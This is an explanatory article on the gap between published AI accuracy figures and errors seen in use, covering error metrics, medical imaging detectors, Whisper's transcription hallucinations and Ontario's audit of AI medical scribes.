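# Why AI systems make more errors in use than their benchmark results suggest

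## Robustness claims, field audits and how errors are counted

A developer's published accuracy figure for an AI system describes its performance on a particular test, and users often meet more errors than the figure suggests. Software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared up to 2021 for flagging bleeds and blocked arteries on head scans had caught, on average, 93.6% of true cases in tests before clearance, according to Yuba and Iwasaki's *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (2022). In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues ran three approved bleed detectors on scans from one Stockholm hospital, and the products caught 61%, 64% and 90% of the bleeds.

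A gap like this can arise without anyone cheating, because the figures come from different scans, chosen by different people. Independent testers sometimes confirm a published figure, and occasionally a benchmark makes a system look worse than it is. Telling these cases apart requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

### Claims and checks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. A score of 90% means the system got 90% of those items right, but it doesn't establish that the system would get 90% of all the similar items that could have been written. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls accuracy on that wider set "generalized accuracy" and estimates it with a statistical model instead of taking it directly from the score.

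A robustness claim is a published statement that a system stays accurate when its inputs vary, for instance in background noise, accent, scanner or codebase (a software project's code). Such a claim can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to build or test a system and those it receives in use. In radiology, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) points to differences between hospitals in patients, scanners, imaging protocols and disease rates. One study in the review tried a neck-fracture detector on older trauma patients. The detector was robust at finding fractures, catching 86% of them against 85% in the original test, but the share of fracture-free patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%.

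Engineers also call a system robust when it withstands deliberate attack. For example, an attacker might change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the system's answer. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "robustness" to cover both such attacks and naturally occurring shifts. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) separates attacks from variation caused by the surroundings or the equipment, such as sensor noise. European law makes a similar distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* summary of the AI Act's rule on accuracy and robustness, high-risk systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, while attacks come under cybersecurity.

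The subject here is natural variation, such as unfamiliar accents, a different scanner or an untidy codebase, rather than deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for the worst input available, so a system can fail under nearly every attack and still make few errors in ordinary use. A system that resists attacks can also make many errors in ordinary use, since a defence against tampered images does not help it understand a patient's mumbled speech.

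A field audit is a measurement of errors by people independent of the developer, on material from ordinary use. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary material, a random sample of urgent head scans from 44 UK hospitals. But four of its seven authors worked for Qure.ai, a maker of brain-scan software. This does not make the numbers wrong, but it means the paper is not a field audit in this sense, despite its title.

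NIST uses the related term "field testing" for trials in which people use an application in realistic settings. In a pilot on chatbot applications, NIST (2025) used annotators' judgements and testers' questionnaires to calculate a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. A travel planner scored 0.72 on scripted prompts and 2.36 with field testers, but a meal planner scored 6.30 on scripted prompts and 2.80 in the field. A fixed set of prompts can therefore understate or overstate an application's risk in the field. The field testers had set tasks to carry out, though, so the pilot still differed from ordinary use.

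Anyone who counts errors also needs a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. In medicine this may be a tissue sample, a laboratory test or the agreed reading of several experts. For speech it is normally a careful human transcript. Reference standards also contain mistakes. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a set of notes on scoring speech recognition, reports an error rate of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in its collection, so a perfect recogniser scored against those captions would appear to make errors.

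### Counting wrong words

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A scoring program lines up the software's transcript with the reference transcript with the fewest possible changes. S is the number of substitutions (wrong words in place of the right ones), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words) and N the number of words in the reference.

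Suppose a patient says "there is some extra bleeding" and the transcript reads "there's some extra bleeding". No reader would misunderstand it, but the scoring program counts one substitution and one deletion in five words, a word error rate of 40%. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the dangerous version, "there isn't some extra bleeding", which reverses the meaning but gets a better score, 20%, because it has only one substitution.

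A scorer can avoid the 40% figure by expanding contractions before counting. But the total then depends on such choices, so two published rates may not be comparable. NIST gives this warning about its own figures in its notes, citing the method of matching words, the quality of the reference transcripts and the selection of the test set.

Because N counts only the words in the reference, a transcript with enough insertions can have an error rate above 100%. Hallucinations, meaning output with no basis in the input, such as a sentence nobody said, tend to be counted as insertions. Ten invented words in a thousand-word consultation add one percentage point to the error rate, whether they are fillers like "um" and "you know" or include the name of a drug.

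Ellis and colleagues asked two clinicians to read 298 patient remarks that software had mistranscribed and judge whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate and the other standard measures tracked those judgements poorly, though measures that compare meaning did somewhat better. The clinicians' judgements were also an imperfect standard, since the two agreed on 79% of the remarks before they met to settle their differences.

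*Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines how transcription errors affect medical notes. The researchers added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper model and had a language model turn each transcript into a structured note. Mild, steady noise (an office, a cafeteria, traffic) raised the word error rate from 16.54% to 17.25%, but the share of unsafe notes rose from 13.6% to 27.2%. When the noise was other people talking, at the same relative loudness, 66.9% of the notes were unsafe. In one example, the transcript lost the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", one word in a sentence of fifteen, and the note wrongly recorded a rash. Another language model graded the notes against facts that physicians had checked, so the absolute percentages should be treated with some caution. The increase is more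 reliable because the same model graded the clean and noisy versions. The difference between noise types also suggests that claims of robustness to noise should specify the type of noise.

### Counting missed cases and false alarms

A system that looks for a disease can miss a true case or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* gives counts of both from 432 emergency head scans that the software processed. The reference standard was the joint reading of two radiologists who also had each patient's record and final diagnosis.

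| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raised an alarm | 51 | 39 | 90 |
| Software raised no alarm | 1 | 341 | 342 |
| Total | 52 | 380 | 432 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that a test detects, here 51/52, or 98.1%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it correctly clears, here 341/380, or 89.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 51/90, or 56.7%. All three figures describe the same software on the same scans, so a vendor could correctly advertise 98.1% while a radiologist at the hospital correctly complained that more than four alarms in ten were false.

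Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Writing p for the share of patients who have it:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

In the table, p is 12%. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the positive predictive value falls to 31% when p is 4.5%, the rate in the Stockholm scans, and rises to 91% when p is 50%. Testers often use a rate of about 50% so that they get plenty of true cases without collecting thousands of scans. Test data in which the condition is much more common than in ordinary use is called an enriched test set. It can give a decent estimate of sensitivity, but its positive predictive value doesn't apply to a clinic where the condition is rarer.

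Sensitivity also trades off against specificity. The software typically computes a score for each scan and raises an alarm when the score exceeds an operating threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but produces more false alarms. A buyer therefore learns very little from a sensitivity quoted without the matching specificity, since software that raised an alarm on every scan would have a sensitivity of 100%.

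The remaining problem is small sample size. The 98.1% sensitivity above is based on 52 bleeds, and its conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to nearly 100%. If the software had missed four more bleeds, its sensitivity would have been 90.4%.

### Scoring code by running it

Program code needs a different method, because many different edits can repair the same fault and comparing them word by word with a model answer would be pointless. A typical benchmark task gives the AI system a copy of a software project and a description of a fault or missing feature. The system produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. A script applies the patch and runs automated tests, which are small programs that call the project's code and compare the result with the expected one. Some tests failed before the patch and should now pass, while others passed before and should still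 pass, which guards against repairs that break something else. A task counts as solved if all these tests pass, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks solved. Because the tests are the reference standard, a patch can pass and still be wrong in a way no test checks, or be so clumsy that the project's maintainers would refuse it. A sound patch can also fail if a test requires a detail that was not in the task description.

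Coding benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes a hypothetical benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site, where the best-scoring models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The scores measure memory, yet they barely change between runs and pass every internal check.

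### Grades of evidence

The developer's own test is the weakest evidence about what a new user will experience, and often the only evidence available. Of the 45 FDA-approved medical devices that Yuba and Iwasaki examined, 35 were approved on tests of the software without a doctor involved. The makers of 42 relied on existing clinical data. The head-scan products were tested on an average of about 415 images.

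External validation tests a system on data from places or people that played no part in building it. This step is often missing. Suleman and colleagues screened 318 abstracts for their review and discarded 211 because they reported no external validation. They also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data and nearly a quarter lost a substantial amount. Developers who run their own external validation can still choose the outside hospital and the patients. Suleman and colleagues marked down the neck-fracture study for its choice of patients, 50 with fractures and 50 without.

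A head-to-head evaluation removes some of that freedom because the testers run several vendors' systems on the same data and score them the same way. It is most informative on consecutive real cases, meaning every eligible patient over some period, as in the Stockholm comparison. Two of the three products in that comparison missed more than a third of the bleeds. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5%, but that average would not have helped a hospital choose among the three.

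Researchers often call comparisons like this "real-world", which can mislead readers, because many of these studies use real patients' scans but do not observe live use. The software reads the scans from an archive, sometimes years later, and no doctor acts on the output. The Stockholm hospital was not routinely using any of the three products when the patients came in. Järlevi and colleagues plan to bring the best one into daily work and expect it to do somewhat worse there. All six studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed were also retrospective.

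Only measurement during live use captures what happens once people depend on a system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), argues that controlled tests before release cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions, and that many AI systems give different outputs even for the same input. Doctors may also come to ignore an alarm that is usually false, or to trust the absence of an alarm when they should not. Yuba and Iwasaki mention a cataract detector that was less accurate in a randomised trial than in its pilot study.

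AI systems sometimes perform about as well in live use as makers' figures suggest. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports on three bleed detectors over more than 15 months of routine operation in a city's radiology service. One of them caught 264 of 283 bleeds, or 93.3%, which is about what makers report to regulators. Bleeds made up 26% of the scans, so the detector's share of true alarms would not carry over to a hospital like the one in Stockholm. Some developers also run more demanding tests themselves. The maker of GI Genius, software that points out growths during a colonoscopy, won FDA approval with a randomised trial of 685 patients. Doctors detected adenomas, a type of growth that can turn cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

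## Whisper: a claim of near-human accuracy and audits of its transcripts

Researchers claimed human-level transcription years before OpenAI released Whisper. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) tested a recogniser on two standard sets of recorded telephone calls. Its word error rate was 5.8% on Switchboard, where strangers discuss a set topic, and 11.0% on CallHome, where friends and relatives chat. To measure human performance, they added the recordings to a commercial transcription firm's weekly workload without comment, and the transcribers' error rates were 5.9% and 11.3%. Researchers at IBM suspected that these human rates were too high. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) used three transcribers with good records and a fourth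 to check their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%. IBM's own software came close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but was well behind on CallHome, at 10.3%. Switchboard was also an easier test for software than it looked, because 36 of the 40 people in the test calls appeared in the training data.

Neither company had checked whether its software worked equally well for different groups of speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using about 20 hours of audio matched by the speakers' age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five recognisers had a higher rate for Black speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers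 said identical phrases, which suggests that the errors came more from pronunciation than from vocabulary or grammar.

### What OpenAI claimed in 2022

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 as a model anyone could download. OpenAI's *Introducing Whisper* (2022) describes a system that "approaches human level robustness and accuracy on English speech recognition". It also reports that Whisper makes 50% fewer errors than models that specialise in LibriSpeech, a benchmark of people reading audiobooks aloud. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents the evidence for both claims.

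Before Whisper, the best models had cut their error rate on LibriSpeech to 1.4%, compared with 5.8% for people, yet models trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person on other recordings. Radford and colleagues suggest that this is because the models have trained on recordings from the same collection as the test, while people take it without such training. They therefore trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and tested it on benchmarks whose training data it had not used.

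Whisper's developers use "overall robustness" to mean the average result across many datasets. "Effective robustness" is how much better a model does on unfamiliar datasets than expected from its score on a reference dataset, in this case LibriSpeech. To show the difference, they compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model trained on audiobooks, that had the same LibriSpeech score.

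| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0, word error rate | Whisper, word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean part) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Calls between strangers (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Calls between friends and family (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with African American speakers (CORAAL) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
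| Average of 13 test sets, without the clean audiobooks | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Across the 13 sets (12 other collections and the harder part of LibriSpeech), Whisper made on average 55.2% fewer errors than the comparison model. This is strong evidence that LibriSpeech scores are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. But the comparison model was fragile, so Whisper could make far fewer errors and still get more than a third of the words wrong in a meeting. An Nvidia model in the paper's appendix, trained on a mixture of speech collections, made fewer errors than Whisper on eight of the 12 other collections, including both sets of telephone calls. Some of those collections may have been in its training data, though, which would have given it the familiarity that Radford and colleagues wanted to exclude.

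The scores also depend on how the researchers cleaned up the text before counting errors. Their program deleted fillers such as "um" and anything in brackets, expanded contractions, changed British spellings to American ones and turned written-out numbers into digits. On several datasets this cut the word error rate by up to half. Much of this is reasonable, since Whisper had not been trained on each dataset's house style. But the researchers wrote the rules by looking for places where plain scoring penalised Whisper unfairly, and they acknowledge that this could favour their model. As a check, they rescored everything with the rules from the 2020 study of racial disparities. The two sets of rules gave similar results on most datasets, but OpenAI's lowered Whisper's error rate more than its rivals' on both sets of telephone calls and on readings from the Wall Street Journal.

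The comparison with people rests mainly on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, which the researchers sent to five professional transcription services. Four services used only human transcribers, and their error rate was a fraction of a percentage point below Whisper's. The fifth used human transcribers assisted by software, and its error rate was 1.15 points below Whisper's. The phrase "approaches human level" is fair for average word errors on recordings like these.

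Radford and colleagues also wrote that many of Whisper's remaining errors were not the kind a person makes. It could repeat a phrase over and over, or produce a "complete hallucination", a transcript unrelated to the audio. They gave no rate for these errors, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention them.

### An audit of 13,140 clips

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, measured how often it happens. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Interviewers ask both groups to talk about their lives, retell a fairy tale or describe pictures. The archive licenses its audio for research only, so OpenAI is unlikely to have trained on it. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and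 7,805 from the control group. They ran every clip through OpenAI's online Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

The researchers found the hallucinations by comparing two transcripts of each clip, one from April and one from May, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. A program picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers reviewed those clips by hand. In one clip the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript also included text about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript included text about dipping something in egg wash. The method misses any invented text that was the same both times, so the count is probably too low.

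People cite two totals from this study, 187 and 312. Of the 13,140 clips, 187 (1.4%) produced a hallucination in at least one run. Whisper transcribed each clip twice, and 312 of the 374 transcripts of those 187 clips contained invented text. Those 312 are 1.2% of all the transcripts from both runs, so "roughly 1%" is right on either count.

The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% contained what they call false authority, such as a web address or a thank-you to an audience. In one alarming example, Whisper added a sentence about a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people to a speaker's description of a boy and an umbrella. Other additions were merely odd, like "Thank you for watching!" after a line about Cinderella, and a stricter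 reader might not call that a harm. The 38% depends much more on the researchers' judgement than the 1.4% does.

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The researchers suspected pauses, which took up 41% of the average clip in the aphasia group and 15% in the control group. Their statistical model supports this, but the effect is modest and pauses are only part of the explanation. Going from 15% to 41% silence would raise the odds of a hallucination by about 28%, other things being equal, while ten more spoken words would raise them by about 75%.

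In December 2023 the team ran the 187 clips again, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, because 125 of the 187 had produced hallucinations in both of the spring runs. The researchers attributed the drop to an update that OpenAI had made in late November. They also ran the clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. This second conclusion is weaker because they had selected the clips on which Whisper failed, so the comparison could not reveal clips on which a rival fails and Whisper does not.

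### Why the words appear, and why the average hides them

Whisper's two main parts are an encoder, which turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a numerical representation, and a decoder, which writes the transcript from it one piece of a word at a time. The decoder chooses each piece using both the sound and the text it has already written, much as a chatbot continues a sentence. The earlier text helps with mumbled words because it narrows down what the speaker could have meant. During a pause, the sound provides very little information, so the decoder relies mostly on what tends to come next in the transcripts Whisper learned from. Many online transcripts are video captions, which would explain why Whisper sometimes writes "thanks for watching" when nobody is speaking.

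Koenecke and colleagues put this forward as a hypothesis, but Radford and colleagues had already seen something like it during development. Early versions of Whisper kept inserting plausible but wrong names for the speakers, because many of the training transcripts named the speaker. Brief further training on transcripts without names stopped this. OpenAI had also trained Whisper to output a special marker when a segment contains no speech. The marker alone was too unreliable for detecting silence, so the researchers combined it with the probability the model assigned to its text.

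These fabrications barely change the average word error rate. The audit's clips contained roughly 189,000 spoken words. If each of the 187 affected clips gained ten invented words, the overall error rate would rise by about one percentage point, less than the effect of some of OpenAI's text-cleaning rules. In separate work on ordinary word errors, Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper performed about as well as OpenAI's figures suggested. However, users could learn almost nothing from those figures about their chance of finding a fabricated sentence.

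### Accounts from users

The Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reports much higher figures, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen engineers and researchers. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, before he tried to improve the model. An engineer reported them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and another developer reported them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts.

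These are individual accounts, and the article gives no data that others could check. The three people may also have meant different things by "hallucination". Schellmann co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the audit are not fully independent. Still, the accounts conflict with the audit less than they appear to, because they describe whole transcripts and the audit counted clips of about ten seconds. If 1.4% of such clips produce an invention, a 19-minute recording has an 80% chance of producing at least one, and most public meetings last longer than that. The calculation is rough, since meetings differ from interviews and software processes long recordings in longer pieces, but it shows that "1% of clips" and "eight in ten meetings" could both be true.

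OpenAI replied that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback such as the researchers' findings when it updates its models. It had already advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where inaccuracy could seriously affect the outcome, but medical centres were using Whisper-based tools to write up consultations.

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori and colleagues, 2024) audited four speech recognisers on ordinary conversations between patients and visiting nurses, using careful manual transcripts as the reference standard. Whisper's median word error rate was 84%, against 39% for Amazon's general service. These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's, partly because a correctly transcribed word could count as wrong if the software assigned it to the wrong speaker. Whisper still did far worse than Amazon's service on the same conversations.

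In this audit, the Amazon service's median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review. The difference is about as large as the one in 2020. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 400 studies, also describes higher error rates for African American English. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition failures made African American users feel othered. OpenAI's original tests could not have revealed a racial gap in Whisper, because they included interviews with African American speakers but no matched interviews with white speakers.

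### Newer systems in 2026

Hallucination is not specific to OpenAI's systems. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WildASR from recordings of real people in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and tested seven systems on it, including a later Whisper model (Large V3) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On very short English remarks, such as "stop" or "how are you", between 20.5% and 38.5% of outputs contained hallucinations, depending on the system. Whisper's rate was 21.4%, among the lowest. When the researchers cut English recordings off in mid-sentence, the rates were 6% to 12%, as systems completed the unfinished sentences. These rates are not comparable with the 1.4% from 2023, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult material and also counted small changes that reverse the meaning, such as "can" becoming "can't".

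On clean read speech, the seven systems had an average error rate of 5.7% across the four languages. Some robustness claims held up, with error rates of 2.2% to 6.8% for accented English and below 3% for English speakers over 50. Error rates were much higher for children, at 18% to 29% in English. Whisper had an error rate of 21.7% on real children's speech but only 3.7% on the same words synthesised in a child's voice, so a developer who tested on synthetic speech would have missed the problem.

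Another test inserted three to five bursts of steady noise, each under half a second, between stretches of speech. The average error rate rose from 4.1% to 6.7% on read English and from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation. On Japanese and Korean conversation it rose to about 140% (counted in characters), because the systems added a lot of text. A vendor that tested only on read speech could truthfully claim robustness to this noise, even though the claim would be badly wrong for conversation. Human listeners had an error rate of 4.7% on samples from the benchmark, so the recordings were not simply unintelligible.

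Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested more recent products in October and November 2026. They streamed dictated messages to eleven systems at the speed of speech, as a microphone would. In a quiet room, Zoom's recogniser had an error rate of 7.4% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's error rate rose to 34.7%, mostly because it left out words, while OpenAI's rose only to 8.8%. One person recorded all the English messages, and only 16 of them were whispered, but the difference reappeared with 107 other speakers, for whom Zoom's error rate was 25.0% and OpenAI's was 2.1%. The researchers work for a company that sells dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, so they have an interest in rivals doing badly. They have released their English recordings and every transcript, so others can check the scores.

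They also ran Whisper in nine set-ups and included ten clips in which nobody speaks. Some set-ups used the obvious remedy for invented text, a voice activity detector such as Silero or TEN, which discards any stretch of audio it classifies as containing no speech.

| How the researchers ran Whisper | Errors, quiet room | Errors, whispered speech | Silent clips that produced text |
|---|---|---|---|
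| OpenAI's Whisper-1, whole recording at once | 5.5% | 7.7% | 10 of 10 |
| OpenAI's streaming Whisper | 8.2% | 8.9% | 0 of 10 |
| Whisper Large V3, no audio discarded | 8.3% | 10.1% | 6 of 10 |
| Whisper Large V3, Silero discards silence | 8.0% | 51.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Whisper Large V3, TEN discards silence | 7.2% | 10.7% | 2 of 10 |

Whisper-1 had the lowest word error rates of the nine on both quiet and whispered speech, so it would be the choice by that measure. But it also produced text for every silent clip, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." Large V3's invented text was more innocuous, a stray full stop or "so". Silero stopped the invented text completely, but it mistook so much of the whispering for silence that nearly half of the whispered words were missing from the transcript. Lowering its threshold for what counts as speech helped only a little. TEN did much better on whispers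 but let some text through on silence. OpenAI's streaming version avoided both failures on these few clips, though users waited about twice as long for its text as for the self-hosted model's.

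## AI note-takers for doctors: Ontario's approval of 20 products

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A speech recogniser such as Whisper turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then picks out what seems clinically relevant and rewrites it under headings such as history, examination and plan.

Errors can enter during transcription or when the language model writes the note. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), a Toronto geriatrician recalls a scribe that recorded a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq, and another patient, who had two drinks a week, as a non-drinker. He attributes such mistakes to transcription. Even with a perfect transcript, the language model can add a blood test that nobody ordered or drop a symptom. Word error rate is no use for scoring notes, because a good note leaves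 out most of the conversation. Someone with medical training has to judge whether the missing parts mattered.

### Ontario's test

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran a competition to draw up a list of approved AI scribes for doctors to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a special report published on 12 May, describes how the agency chose them. The auditor's staff read the scores and comments that Supply Ontario's evaluators had written during the competition, but did not test any scribes themselves.

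Bidders first had to declare that their products met certain requirements, including that they produced comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their own software and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that they had not edited them. Medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, checked the notes for accuracy and completeness. They found problems with all 20 of the products that Ontario went on to approve:

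- Nine products invented content, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or a finding of "no masses".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

The two counts in the last item explain why published accounts of the audit disagree. The trade-press article *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) gives 17 of 20 for missing information, while the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which the auditor spoke, gives 30% (six of 20). Both are correct, but if the other two items count products that failed on either recording, the figure comparable with them is 17.

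These results had little influence on which products Ontario approved. Note accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, and the approved products scored 12 on average. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, and being willing to sign the standard contract without changes was worth 53. Bidders needed 371 points in total but had no minimum to meet on any criterion, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

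Supply Ontario also relied on the vendors' own claims for much of the rest of its evaluation. Eleven of the 20 vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification, and five supplied no assessment of security threats and privacy risks. Vendors had to describe how they guarded against bias, for instance with unfamiliar accents, but did not have to show any test results. Nobody watched the software produce the notes, and the auditor pointed out that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the output. If any vendor did, its product's true error rate was higher than the evaluators saw.

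### How much two conversations can show

The test is good evidence that errors were common. The evaluators checked two notes from each of the 20 products and found invented information from nine products. If only one in 20 of each product's notes contained invented information, they would have found it from about two.

The evaluation is much weaker evidence about any single product. A product that invents something in a quarter of its notes still has a 56% chance of producing two clean ones, so the 11 products with no reported inventions were not necessarily better than the other nine. The 40 notes also came from only two conversations. One easily misheard drug name could account for most of the 12 wrong drugs, in which case the 60% figure would mostly reflect that name rather than how often scribes get drugs wrong in general. Two scripted recordings also can't show how often errors occur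 in a real clinic, with its interruptions and range of accents. The vendors operated the equipment during this head-to-head evaluation.

### The replies

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that practitioners always review the notes before making a decision and that the hallucinations had arisen only in testing. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* reports his reply and the answer from the auditor general, Shelley Spence, that her own doctor was already using a scribe. Crawford is right that the audit does not document an error in any real patient's record. But the tests were of products that Ontario then approved, and the arrangement for buying them has been running since April 2025. The test errors are therefore a reason to expect errors in use unless the products have changed.

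The scribes have probably improved since the audit. Will Falk, a health-care consultant quoted in *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, said that the audit described scribes from 2024 and that newer generations were better. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped to develop a scribe, told Glauser much the same. This is plausible given how much language models have improved, but neither of them pointed to a repeat of the test on the 20 products. A later national programme required live demonstrations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute, and has supported more than 11.5 million consultations. About 90% of its clinicians called their scribe valuable, and about 80% reported a significant drop in mental load. These are real benefits, but they don't show how accurate the notes are.

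Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying that its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, say the hallucinations found in the audit concern them less than the agency's failure to check vendors' statements. The agency had assured doctors that approved scribes met provincial requirements. The doctors' concern helps explain why published claims and independent results differ, since vendors declared that their notes were comprehensive and evaluators using two recordings found that they were not.

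The reply that doctors review the notes is harder to assess. OntarioMD advised doctors to check every note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, published on 4 December, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy. The protection it gives depends on how often drafts contain errors and how easily a doctor can spot them.

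### Errors per sentence and errors per note

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower-sounding figure, with hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product, so this is a developer's test, though an unusually thorough one. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to compare different instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

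The study used written transcripts, mostly of mock consultations, so it tested only the language model's step and could not measure speech-recognition errors such as a misheard drug name.

The same paper gives an omission rate of 3.45%. This is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, not of the 12,999 sentences, and 1,712 of the transcript sentences contained something relevant that the note left out. The percentage is lower because transcripts include greetings and small talk that no note should contain. On average, each note had 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinated sentences. The reviewers classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 17% of the omissions. Because omissions were much more common, there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

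A doctor signs whole notes, so the chance of an error somewhere in the note matters more than the chance of one in a given sentence. The notes in this study averaged 29 sentences. If every sentence had the same 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination in a 30-sentence note would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 0.36

A hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences could therefore mean that more than a third of notes contain a hallucination. That estimate assumes hallucinations occur independently, which is doubtful because one mistake can affect several sentences. A model that wrongly records a patient as having diabetes may repeat the error in the history, the assessment and the plan. If hallucinated sentences always came in threes, the same 1.47% would affect only about 14% of notes, but each of those notes would contain at least three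 hallucinated sentences.

The rate also varied with the set-up. The best experiment produced three hallucinations in 25 notes, and the worst produced 54, more than a quarter of the study's total. In the worst experiment, the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, a step meant to organise the details precisely. The 1.47% is therefore an average across set-ups, and no single user would experience it. Even the best result may understate the error rate on new consultations, since the researchers refined their instructions by comparing results on the same consultations.

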